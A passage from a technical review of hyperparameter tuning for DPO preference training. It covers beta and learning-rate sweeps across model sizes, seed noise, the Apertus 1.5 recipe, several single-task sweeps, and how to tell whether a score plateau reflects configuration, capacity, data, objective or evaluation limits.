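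A developer who starts nine runs, stops six of them after 30 percent of training and finishes the other three uses the compute of 9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.8 full runs instead of 9. Keeping three runs is safer than keeping one because early leaders sometimes change. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation was 0.08 after 96 updates and recovered to 0.72 after 144. For Llama 3.2 1B, the eventual winner first took the lead after 1,400 updates.

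These correlations probably overstate how well a short trial predicts the final score of a new run. The early and final scores come from the same run, so both reflect the same random seed. The learning rate also followed the schedule for a full run, so it was still high at the 30 percent mark. In a run planned to end there, the learning rate would already have fallen, and the run's ranking might be different.

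The partial runs also provide some evidence that training length does not fully explain the difference between datasets. After 600 steps, a Dolci run has had more updates than an entire UltraFeedback run, and the 8B and 14B rankings were already fairly close to their final order. If short runs alone favoured high learning rates, those early rankings should have looked more like the UltraFeedback ones. With correlations of 0.76 and 0.63, length may still have some effect.

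### Search algorithms

Developers can let an algorithm choose each setting from the results so far instead of running a fixed grid. Mahadik and colleagues compared random search with four such methods. TPE and CQR use completed runs to predict which settings are likely to be good. ASHA stops the weaker half of the runs at several checkpoints, and BOHB combines early stopping with a model that predicts promising settings.

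They simulated these searches with formulas that use the 10 to 18 settings measured at each size to estimate the score at any learning rate and beta. With two runs in parallel and enough time for eight full runs in a row, CQR beat random search under all four versions of the formula, by 0.08 to 0.16 on the standardized chat score. With time for only one full run in a row, no method was detectably better than random search, because time ran out before the algorithms had learned anything.

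The gains are modest and depend on how well the formulas interpolate between the few measured settings. They also vary with model size. At 1.7B no method clearly beat random search, while at 14B ASHA gained 0.29 under one of the formulas.

Language models can also run such searches. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared them with classical methods at choosing settings for training a small language model from a fixed set of options. The classical algorithms TPE and CMA-ES beat the language-model agents, but a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model did best. That task wasn't DPO, so the methods may rank differently here.

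### Beta 0.01 at the edge of the grid

On Dolci, a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall score at all five Qwen3 sizes. This looks like a strong recommendation, but 0.01 was also the lowest beta in the grid. The invented win rates below show why that matters:

| Beta | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 41 | 47 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Second possibility | 57 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

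If a sweep over betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 gives scores of 50, 46 and 42, then 0.01 may be the best beta, or the score may keep rising below it. The sweep shows only that lower was better within the range tested. At 4B, Mahadik and colleagues did add another beta, but it was 0.08, and a better result was less likely in that direction.

Other work suggests that lower betas are worth trying. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a DPO beta of 0.003 worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. Any extension of the grid should also include lower learning rates, because preference pairs keep affecting training for longer at a low beta. At 8B, the best chat setting had the lowest beta and the lowest learning rate tested (4e-7). Six more runs at that size, with betas of 0.0025 and 0.005 at learning rates of 2e-7, 4e-7 and 8e-7, would take about 630 GPU-hours of training.

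At 14B, Mahadik and colleagues tested learning rates down to 8e-8, and 4e-7 was still the best for chat. With beta at 0.01, scores were lower at both 1e-7 and 8e-7, so the best rate probably lies between those two values. The result could change at another beta, since they tried the two lowest rates only at 0.01.

On UltraFeedback, the best settings were at the opposite edge of the grid from those on Dolci. The best learning rate was the highest tested at every model size, and the best beta was also the highest tested from 1.7B upwards. The true optimum may therefore lie outside the grid, even further from the Dolci settings.

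This preference for a beta of 0.04 conflicts with Gorbatovski and colleagues and Qu and colleagues, who got their best results on UltraFeedback at 0.003 and 0.01. They chose settings by chat scores, while seven of the eleven votes in the overall score here come from static benchmarks, and this weighting may favour a model that has changed less. The supervised starting models also differed.

### One seed per setting

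The sweep used one seed per setting, so it can't show how much a score would vary between repeated runs, but other studies give a rough idea. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO on Qwen3-4B raised a score by 0.089 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010, or about 11 percent of the gain.

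If seeds had the same relative effect on Elo, the 176-point gain at 4B would vary by about 20 points, and the difference between two settings by about 28. A gap of 20 or 30 points between neighbouring cells could then easily be noise, while the 295-point gap would be about ten times the noise. This estimate is rough because the tasks are so different, and seed noise can be larger, as in Li's mathematics runs, where the spread between seeds was 2.27 points.

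Evaluation also adds noise. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports standard errors of about 0.4 to 1.8 points per model on AlpacaEval 2. The winner also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Mahadik and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their eleven benchmarks, the original overall winner on the shared grid stayed first in only 48 to 71 percent of samples.

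The exact best setting at each size is therefore uncertain, and so are the transfer regrets that depend on it. Training the top three settings at each size with two more seeds would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, compared with 6,723 for the Qwen3 runs on Dolci.

Patterns that recur across sizes are more reliable than single cells. If the three shared betas were equally good, the chance of 0.01 being best on the shared grid at all five sizes would be (1/3)^5, or 0.4 percent. But all the runs used the same seed and probably saw the pairs in the same order, so the five results aren't fully independent.

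## Sweeps for a released model and for single tasks

Mahadik and colleagues ran a dense grid to study the settings themselves. Developers who need a working model often search less and stop when the results are good enough. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for Apertus 1.5, a family of open 8- and 70-billion-parameter language models from Swiss public research institutions.

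### Plain DPO on the 8B model

The first sweep started from a supervised version of the previous model, Apertus 1.0 8B, which averaged 47.8 percent on 16 benchmarks. Xu, Turki and colleagues ran plain DPO at every combination of four learning rates (5e-8 to 1e-6), five betas (0.01 to 1.0) and three batch sizes (128, 256 and 512), for 60 runs. The best run averaged 51.9 percent, with a beta of 0.05, a learning rate of 5e-7 and a batch size of 512. The next nine scored within 0.5 points of it. All ten used a beta of 0.1 or lower, and nine used a learning rate of 5e-7 or 1e-6.

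With averages this close, the choice among the ten seems unimportant, but the models behave quite differently. These three runs all used batches of 512:

| | Supervised start | Beta 0.01, rate 5e-7 | Beta 0.05, rate 5e-7 | Beta 0.1, rate 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 47.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 5.1 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 60.1 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
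| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 78.5 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 57.7 |

The lowest beta gave the best chat score but left the model worse at following precise instructions than it was before DPO. AlpacaEval alone accounts for about half of the best run's average gain, because its 32.6-point increase, averaged over 16 benchmarks, contributes 2.0 of the 4.1 points. A developer who cared more about precise instruction following than chat would have chosen a different run.

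### Length normalization and a joint sweep

Xu, Turki and colleagues then tried length-normalized DPO, which needs much larger betas. If both answers have 250 tokens, a beta of 25 on the per-token margin has the same effect as a beta of 0.1 on the ordinary margin. The table gives the average score at each setting, with a batch size of 128. "No gain" means that the run did not improve on the supervised model it started from.

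| Learning rate | Beta 0.5 | Beta 2.5 | Beta 5 | Beta 25 | Beta 50 | Beta 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-8 | 48.0 | 47.8 | no gain | 47.8 | – | – |
| 1e-7 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| 5e-7 | no gain | no gain | 50.4 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| 1e-6 | no gain | no gain | no gain | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 |

The best beta is 5 at a learning rate of 1e-7 and 25 at the two higher rates. At those higher rates, the smallest betas fail altogether, probably because a small beta lets each preference pair keep changing the model for longer.

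These results show how tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. A developer who fixed the learning rate at 1e-7 would choose a beta of 5. Varying the learning rate at that beta would then confirm 1e-7, and the search would end at 51.9 percent, below the 53.4 percent found by the joint sweep. The best plain DPO run also scored 51.9 percent, so length normalization would seem to make no difference.

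In the first version of this grid, the best setting had the highest beta and learning rate tested, 25 and 1e-6. Xu, Turki and colleagues then added betas of 50 and 100, and the scores fell. They didn't add higher learning rates, although the scores at all three high betas were still rising at 1e-6. In a later check on an early Apertus 1.5 model, a rate of 5e-6 changed the averages by at most 0.1 points, so raising the rate would probably gain little at a beta of 25. Higher rates haven't been tested at betas of 50 and 100.

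The results include no spread between seeds, but the differences between batch sizes offer a rough substitute. At a beta of 0.05 and a rate of 5e-7, the three plain DPO runs scored 51.9, 51.4 and 51.4, and at a beta of 0.1 they scored 51.8, 51.6 and 51.5. Length normalization's lead of about 1.4 points is roughly three times the largest of these differences. Plain DPO also had 60 chances to get a high score by luck, against 22 for the length-normalized loss. Its plateau near 52 percent therefore probably came from the loss. Model capacity can't have been the limit, because the same starting model exceeded that score with length normalization. On AlpacaEval, however, the best length-normalized run scored 7.5 points lower than the best plain run.

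### Online DPO and the move to 70B

In online DPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and training uses the best and worst as a preference pair. Starting from an early Apertus 1.5 8B model, Xu, Turki and colleagues tried three learning rates with beta fixed at 0.1. The average rose by 3.3 points at 1e-6, 4.4 at 5e-6 and 3.2 at 1e-5. Length-normalized DPO on fixed pairs gained 3.7 points from the same starting model, so whether online training looks better than offline training depends on the online learning rate.

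A software error made these online runs take their answers from the starting model instead of the current one. Xu, Turki and colleagues fixed the error but kept the rate of 5e-6, which they had chosen for a somewhat different method.

They also compared ways of combining the two methods, and scored the results on a separate set of benchmarks that they had not used for tuning:

| | Supervised start | Offline | Online | Offline, then online | Both mixed |
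|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development benchmarks | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 49.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.8 |

The order is the same on both sets, so the ranking is less likely to come from overfitting to the development benchmarks. Even so, the released 8B model used online DPO alone, which matched the mixture on the final supervised models and needed fewer stages.

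The 8B settings did not carry over to 70B. On the supervised Apertus 1.0 70B model, online DPO with a learning rate of 5e-6 and a beta of 0.1 cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 160. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and mathematics from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average still rose from 46.3 to 47.6, so it did not reveal these losses. A learning rate of 2e-6 with a beta of 0.25 raised the average to 49.1 and left coding almost unchanged at 60.0. The learning rate and beta changed together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

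For the 70B version of Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues put offline DPO first because an earlier reinforcement learning stage had made the answers short. Offline DPO doubled their length and reached an average of 56.1, compared with 55.5 for online DPO. But the online run reused the 8B settings, so better tuning might have closed that gap.

These are the settings behind the released models, each for one epoch:

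| | 8B, online | 70B, offline | 70B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | plain | length-normalized | plain |
| Beta | 0.1 | 25 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 5e-6 | 1e-6 | 2.5e-6 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 | 512 |
| Updates | 948 | about 1,920 | 474 |

The 70B model's offline settings come from the sweep on the older 8B model, and its combination of online settings is not among the reported trials. The whole preference stage raised the development average from 49.3 to 54.8 percent at 8B and from 55.3 to 61.2 percent at 70B, so the recipe is a sensible starting point for similar models. There may be better settings, especially at 70B.

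### A flat sweep after strong supervised training

Sweeps for a single task are usually smaller still, and the starting model can determine their results. Feng and Yang started their DPO sweep from a paraphrase detector that had already reached 89.87 percent accuracy in nine epochs of supervised training. At a learning rate of 5e-6, betas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave 89.72, 89.75 and 89.69 percent. Raising the rate to 2e-5 at a beta of 0.2 gave 89.61 percent. These scores span 0.14 points, or about 57 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set.

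All four scores are slightly below the starting model's 89.87 percent, so the lowest learning rate may have done best simply because its smaller steps did the least harm. A later run with the best settings reached 90.05 percent at its fifth epoch, but this gain of only 0.18 points comes from the best epoch of a single run.

The loss helps to explain why so little changed. The detector computes one number for each of its two labels, "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase". If z is the right label's number minus the wrong label's, the probability of the right label is σ(z). Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model, which makes it

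loss = −log σ(βz)

At a beta of 1, this is the ordinary supervised loss, −log of the correct label's probability. Other betas only rescale z. The preference pairs also came from labels the model had already seen in supervised training, so the DPO stage added no new information.

The strong start probably makes the settings seem to matter less than they do. Feng and Yang also ran DPO on the pretrained model, without supervised training, and reached 89.46 percent. From that start, a learning rate far too low would have left the model hardly able to do the task. The grid was also narrow, covering a fourfold range of learning rates and a fivefold range of betas, so it may not have included a very bad setting.

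The model and data seem to limit accuracy whichever of these training methods is used, since supervised training, DPO alone and two combinations of them all finished between 89.46 and 90.05 percent. With full training, accuracy on the training data kept rising after development accuracy had levelled off, so the model could still fit more examples but had difficulty generalizing from them.

### Low-rank training as a capacity question

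With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the gap between training and development accuracy was smaller and development accuracy levelled off lower, as one would expect from a model with too little capacity. Supervised LoRA training converged at 87.70 percent, but DPO then raised the score to 88.48 percent with matrices of the same size, so the earlier plateau was not a strict capacity limit.

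Capacity may still explain some of the remaining 1.57-point gap to full training, but so may the learning rate. Feng and Yang used one rate, 2e-4, for supervised LoRA training at all three sizes. LoRA multiplies the product of its added matrices by α/r, where α is a constant and the rank r sets the size of the matrices. With α at 16, the multiplier was 4 at rank 4, 2 at rank 8 and 1 at rank 16. The largest version had the smallest multiplier, so it may have learned more slowly, which would help explain why it did worst. A learning-rate sweep at each rank would separate the effects of capacity and step size.

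### Three betas for clinical notes

In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rewrite intensive-care nursing notes in a clear, professional form. They compared three betas by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The baseline was a supervised model trained on 500 examples.

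| | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | p-value against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 15.19 | 3.12 | – |
| Beta 0.01 | 14.20 | 2.95 | 0.042 |
| Beta 0.05 | 13.98 | 2.87 | 0.012 |
| Beta 0.1 | 14.12 | 2.91 | 0.035 |

With three tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167, and only beta 0.05 passes. Fan and colleagues conclude that 0.05 is a robust optimum, but each test compares one beta with the supervised baseline, so the result is evidence that 0.05 beats the baseline, not that it beats 0.01 or 0.1. The improvements at 0.05 and 0.1 are nearly the same, 1.21 and 1.07, though their p-values fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

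The p-values allow a rough estimate of the noise. A p-value of 0.012 means that the improvement of 1.21 is about 2.5 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.48. Beta 0.05 leads beta 0.1 by 0.14 and beta 0.01 by 0.22, both less than half a standard error. A direct paired test between two betas could be more precise, because the two models probably write similar notes, but its standard error would have to be less than a quarter as large for even the larger gap to be significant.

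Perplexity is also a doubtful way to choose a setting for medical notes, because an invented number can be as fluent as a real one. In one sample, the DPO model wrote that a patient's oxygen level on the ventilator had come down from 60 to 50 percent, although the original note gave only the 50.

### One setting at a time for legal reward models

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used DPO to train a model that judges answers to legal questions. It should prefer answers that the retrieved documents support, and refusals when the documents are insufficient. Starting from Ministral-8B and 2,540 preference pairs, they varied one setting at a time around a default and measured accuracy on 373 general test pairs:

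| Setting | Accuracy in percent, with the default in bold |
|---|---|
| Beta | 0.01: 70.1; 0.05: 71.8; **0.1: 73.7**; 0.2: 72.9 |
| Learning rate | 5e-6: 70.5; **2e-5: 73.7**; 5e-5: 72.1; 1e-4: 69.4 |
| LoRA rank | 8: 71.0; 16: 72.2; **32: 73.7** |
| Epochs | 1: 69.8; 2: 72.5; **3: 73.7** |

Each setting had one seed. In a later experiment, three seeds of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If that holds here, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. The drop of 3.6 points at beta 0.01 is more than four standard errors, and the drop at a learning rate of 1e-4 is about five. The 0.8-point difference between betas of 0.1 and 0.2 is less than one standard error and amounts to three test pairs. The sweep is good evidence against the extreme values but doesn't show which of the middle betas is best. Because Franzone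 and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same test pairs, 73.7 percent is probably a little too high.

Franzone and colleagues then reused the default settings on rewritten data. In the original legal pairs, refusals had about 11 tokens and the competing answers about 100, so the model could learn to tell them apart by length. They had a language model rewrite one side of these pairs to make the lengths similar. They did not repeat the sweep, reasoning that the training procedure was the same. But DPO's margin is a sum over tokens, so longer refusals can change how quickly the margin grows and which beta works best.

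On legal test pairs, the rewriting raised accuracy from 66.0 to 84.9 percent, far more than any change of settings had gained on the general test. Poor data could therefore have held the legal score down at every setting. However, Franzone and colleagues had rewritten the legal test pairs in the same way, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to recognize the new style. On the general test, which they left unchanged, the three seeds averaged 72.0 percent, slightly below the earlier 73.7.

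### Domain scores for tool-calling agents

Even a reliable difference in the average can hide a serious failure. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a customer-service agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that calls software tools to look up records and make changes. The training data were 161 preference pairs drawn from the agent's own successes and failures. Tang tried 16 of the 48 possible combinations of four betas, three learning rates and four training lengths, and tested them on 375 tasks in four domains.

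The best configuration used a beta of 0.20, a learning rate of 5e-6 and 100 updates. It raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355, mostly through gains on airline tasks (0.667 to 0.713) and retail tasks (0.289 to 0.319). After 150 updates at the same beta and learning rate, the banking score collapsed to 0.01. A beta of 0.15, a learning rate of 8e-6 and 150 updates severely lowered the airline and retail scores.

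The banking collapse could go unnoticed in an average over all tasks. Banking has 97 of the 375 tasks and its score started at 0.058, so a fall to 0.01 lowers the average by only 0.012. The best configuration's gains in airline and retail add 0.015. A model with both changes would therefore have a slightly higher average, despite failing almost every banking task.

Reward accuracy on the preference pairs did not reveal the damage either. The configuration that ruined airline and retail had slightly higher accuracy than the best configuration (0.94 versus 0.93) and a larger margin. Tang found it more useful to check whether the chosen answers had become more likely than under the reference model, which they had in the best configuration but not in the two damaged ones. This is an easy warning sign to check, though Tang gives these figures for only three of the 16 runs.

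The gain from DPO is uncertain. In airline and retail together, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. If each task were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. Tang also used these same tasks to pick the winner from 16 candidates.

Telecom scores hardly changed, and more tuning would probably not have helped. In about half of the telecom runs, the agent used all 50 steps looking up phone lines and never made a change. The preference pairs did not directly train the agent on when to stop searching, so the limit seems to be the data.

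Sweeping beta may simply trade one goal for another. *Antislop* (2025), a project to rid language models of overused phrases, reports DPO runs on Gemma 3 12B at betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, with a list of 1,000 banned items. At a beta of 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1 percent, but training suppressed only 74.7 percent of the banned items. Lower betas markedly reduced writing quality. A different loss, FTPO, suppressed 94.4 percent on the same data, also with a drop in quality of less than 1 percent. The trade-off therefore came from DPO's loss or from a setting that the beta sweep held fixed, such as the learning rate, rather than from the model or the data.

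## How much a plateau at every setting proves

Feng and Yang's four DPO settings finished within 0.14 points of one another. Such a plateau could mean that the model cannot improve further, but the sweep may also have missed better settings. How much a plateau proves depends on how likely the sweep was to find a better setting if one existed.

Call that chance c. Suppose a developer starts out 50 percent sure that a ceiling is a configuration limit. For simplicity, assume each ceiling has one cause.

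1. If it is a configuration limit, the sweep misses the better settings and shows a plateau with probability 1 − c.
2. If it has any other cause, the sweep always shows a plateau.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a configuration limit after a plateau is 0.5(1 − c) / (0.5(1 − c) + 0.5), or (1 − c)/(2 − c).

Suppose also that capacity, data, objective and evaluation limits share the other 50 percent equally, so each starts at 0.125.

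| Chance c | Configuration limit after a plateau | Capacity limit after a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and real ceilings often have several causes. But in this example, even after a perfect sweep, the probability that limited capacity caused the plateau is one in four, because data, objective and evaluation limits would produce the same plateau.

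The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. A developer who was 80 percent sure of a configuration limit, perhaps because someone else got a higher score from the same model and data, should still consider it 29 percent likely after a sweep with c at 0.9.

### Range, spacing and the number of settings

If good settings fill a share q of the search space, k random trials include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 5 percent, this probability is 37 percent for nine trials and 95 percent for sixty.

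If the good settings lie outside the range, q is zero and more trials don't help. Widening the range may bring them in, but it also spreads the same number of trials over a larger area. Doubling the range of both beta and the learning rate on a logarithmic scale gives four times the area, so the same good region fills only 1.25 percent of it, and nine trials have an 11 percent chance of hitting it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with two search spaces for AdamW, one inside the other. With enough trials the wider space can't do worse, but with a fixed number of trials either one may give the better result.

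The spacing of a grid matters as well. Suppose the good betas span a factor of two, such as 0.02 to 0.04, and this band could lie anywhere within the range. A grid of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would include a good beta only 30 percent of the time. If the learning rate has an equally narrow band and equally wide spacing, the chance of including good values of both is 9 percent.

The chance also drops quickly as more settings affect the score. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found that near the best setting the score falls off roughly as a quadratic. The share of random settings within δ points of the best is then about (δ/w)^(γ/2), where w is the gap between the best and worst scores and γ is the effective number of settings that matter. If w is 20 points and the formula holds over the whole space, the chances of getting within one point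 of the best are:

| Settings that matter | Share within one point | Nine random trials | Sixty random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 37% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 10% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2% | 14% |

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three tasks, none of which involved preference training. With seed noise added, the formula fitted the best 34 to 57 percent of the runs. Developers can fit it to their own random search to get a confidence interval for the best attainable score. This interval is more informative than a plateau, but it applies only to the space they searched.

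### Settings that the sweep left out

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* how much an untuned setting can affect a comparison between optimizers. They reproduced an earlier result in which Adam and RMSProp did worse than simpler optimizers at image classification when only the initial learning rate was tuned. Once they also tuned momentum and ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. It also depended on the learning rate, so they searched over the ratio of the two.

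Even a very large search can miss better settings that lie outside the space it covers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes 2,048 random trials on a small language model, varying the learning rate, weight decay and three other Adam settings. The best loss was 3.34 nats. A search that gave different parts of the network their own settings reached a substantially lower loss. The random trials were almost certain to hit any region filling 5 percent of their space, but that space didn't include separate settings for different parts of the network. Similarly, no learning-rate sweep could have made up for the missing beta in ASFT and ORPO.

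Knowledge from other tasks can raise c without more trials. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025), in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, tried 200 configurations on eight tasks and built lists of five that worked well across them. When they built a list from seven tasks and tested it on the one left out, five trials reached the target for seven of the eight left-out tasks. A list for DPO would probably need contrasting settings, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best setting on one dataset could be the worst on another.

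### Plotting the best score against the number of trials

One way to judge whether a search has run long enough is to plot the best score against the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate this curve from a single random search. In effect, they draw n of its runs at random, with replacement, and calculate the average best score over such draws. If four runs scored 46, 50, 52 and 53, the expected best is 50.3 for one draw, 51.7 for two and 52.5 for four.

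Which method looks better can depend on the number of trials. In one comparison, logistic regression beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but the neural network won with more.

However, a flat curve is weak evidence of a ceiling. No draw can exceed the best run in the search, so the curve has to level off near that score, even if the next trial would have done much better. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also proves that the estimate is biased and proposes an unbiased one. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares three estimators and finds that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which show how little a short search reveals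 about a longer one.

### When the best run is only lucky

Chance can also make a sweep appear to break a ceiling when it hasn't, because the best score among several equally good settings overstates that setting's quality, just as the best checkpoint's score overstates a run's. With a seed spread of 0.6 points, as in Franzone and colleagues' repeated runs, the best of nine equal settings will score about 0.9 points above their mean on average, and the best of sixty about 1.4. A sweep large enough to find rare good settings therefore also produces larger false gains. At the smaller seed spreads of 0.3 to 0.5 points in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, the best of nine would still average 0.4 to 0.7 points above the mean.

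The remedy is to retrain the winning setting with new seeds and leave its original score out of the average. With three new seeds and a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, the average has a standard error of 0.35. The difference between that average and a three-seed average for the old best setting has a standard error of 0.49, so a one-point gain is only about two standard errors.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces a preference loss, GAPO, and reports results from the seed used during development separately from those of three fresh seeds. On the fresh seeds, GAPO beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points.

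Repeating only the evaluation takes less compute than retraining but doesn't replace it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports DPO scores over five sampling seeds, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 5.7 points depending on the mathematics benchmark. Those figures don't include differences between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with the same recipe showed that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance.

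Developers have to divide their compute between new settings and new seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that, on control tasks, the choice of settings caused more variation than the seed, and extra seeds could not make up for a poorly explored search space. It therefore makes sense to use one seed per setting during the search and several for the best few settings. Lourie and colleagues retrained eight image-classification configurations 128 times each and found that the spread between seeds was nearly constant among the better ones, so an estimate of that spread from one good setting may apply to other good settings.

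Rerunning with new seeds doesn't correct for a setting that happens to suit the test items. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure this effect. From 30 random configurations, they compared the one that scored best on the test items with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test items raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with about 4,100 examples. The CIFAR-10 advantage disappeared on a fresh set of images.

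The models' ranking barely changed because each gained about the same amount. Tuning on the test items therefore does less harm when every method is tuned this way than when a single new score is claimed to exceed an old ceiling.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example from preference training. They tested three versions of their method against DPO on 400 prompts, then tested the same models on 800 other prompts:

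| Version | 400 prompts | 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and regularized | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Regularized only | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| Neither | 68.8% | 61.0% |

The version that led by more than four points came last on the new prompts. Nobody had retrained the models in between, so the lead depended on the choice of prompts.

### Tests that separate the remaining causes

After a thorough sweep, changing something other than the settings will usually reveal more than extending the grid. Each cause predicts a different pattern of results:

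| Test | Capacity limit | Data limit | Objective limit | Evaluation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the fit on the training pairs | poor fit, even after long training | good fit, but poor results on new pairs | loss near its minimum, but rankings or answers still poor | good fit on training and new pairs |
| Train a larger model on the same data | score rises | little change | little change | little change |
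| Give the same model more or cleaner data | little change | score rises | little change | little change |
| Use another objective | little change | little change | score rises | little change |
| Use a harder evaluation | models still tie | models still tie | models still tie | better models pull ahead |

One of these tests can shift the probabilities more than the whole sweep did. Suppose a larger model raises the score 80 percent of the time when capacity is the limit and 20 percent of the time otherwise. After a plateau with c at 0.9, the probability of a capacity limit is 0.23. If the larger model then does better, that probability rises to 0.54.

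A harder evaluation is a good first check because it needs no new training. If models that tied on the old test score differently on the new one, the old test failed to detect differences between them. But a harder test may also measure a different ability. Results on harder mathematics problems, for example, are little evidence of whether a chat benchmark has reached its limit.

Checking the fit also takes little compute, but a good fit doesn't show that the model can generalize. Fregonara and colleagues trained each of their models directly on its test data, and all of them reached at least 98.9 percent accuracy there, so they could memorize the answers. The same models scored far lower on most of the tasks after ordinary training. A poor fit doesn't prove a lack of capacity either, because a low learning rate, a short run or contradictory labels can also cause it.

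A larger model needs its own sweep because the best settings change with size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), for example, runs a separate search of up to 30 trials for each combination of compute budget and training data. In one set of experiments, each search starts from the best configuration at the previous budget. As in the Pythia size comparison, the gain over the supervised starting point is a fairer measure than the final score.

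More preference pairs also mean more updates per epoch, so a fair test of adding data keeps the number of updates fixed. Developers who can't get cleaner labels can corrupt the existing ones and see how much the score drops. In *Learning Where It Matters*, randomly flipping an increasing share of labels lowered DPO's reward accuracy from 63.3 to 57.0 percent. Such a drop shows that label quality matters, but it doesn't show that cleaning the original labels would raise the score.

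Reinforcement learning provides a clear example of a plateau caused by the training data. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate new problems during training that the model could solve only some of the time. On one task, Dice, the model reached 71.8, while a baseline levelled off at 33.3, so the model's capacity hadn't caused the baseline's plateau.

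A new objective also needs its own tuning, and any extra setting gives it more chances to do well by luck. For DPO, the formula for the ideal margin can show before training whether the objective itself would leave a pair ranked wrongly.

A negative result in any of these tests is open to the same doubt as the original plateau. Two limits can also apply at once. For example, a larger model may help only when it has more data. Changing either one alone would then do nothing, and the two tests would wrongly seem to rule out both model size and data as causes.

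### Twelve settings without a declared winner

Khorasani and colleagues' study also shows how to report a small sweep. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer an answer. Both of their losses require a larger βΔ when the preference is stronger, and both use a scale learned for each prompt. The advantage-only loss divides βΔ by the scale before subtracting the required amount, while the whole-residual loss subtracts first. The table gives win rates against a DPO model on 224 prompts:

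| Learning rate | Advantage-only, 52 updates | Advantage-only, 104 updates | Whole-residual, 52 updates | Whole-residual, 104 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| 2e-6 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| 5e-6 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

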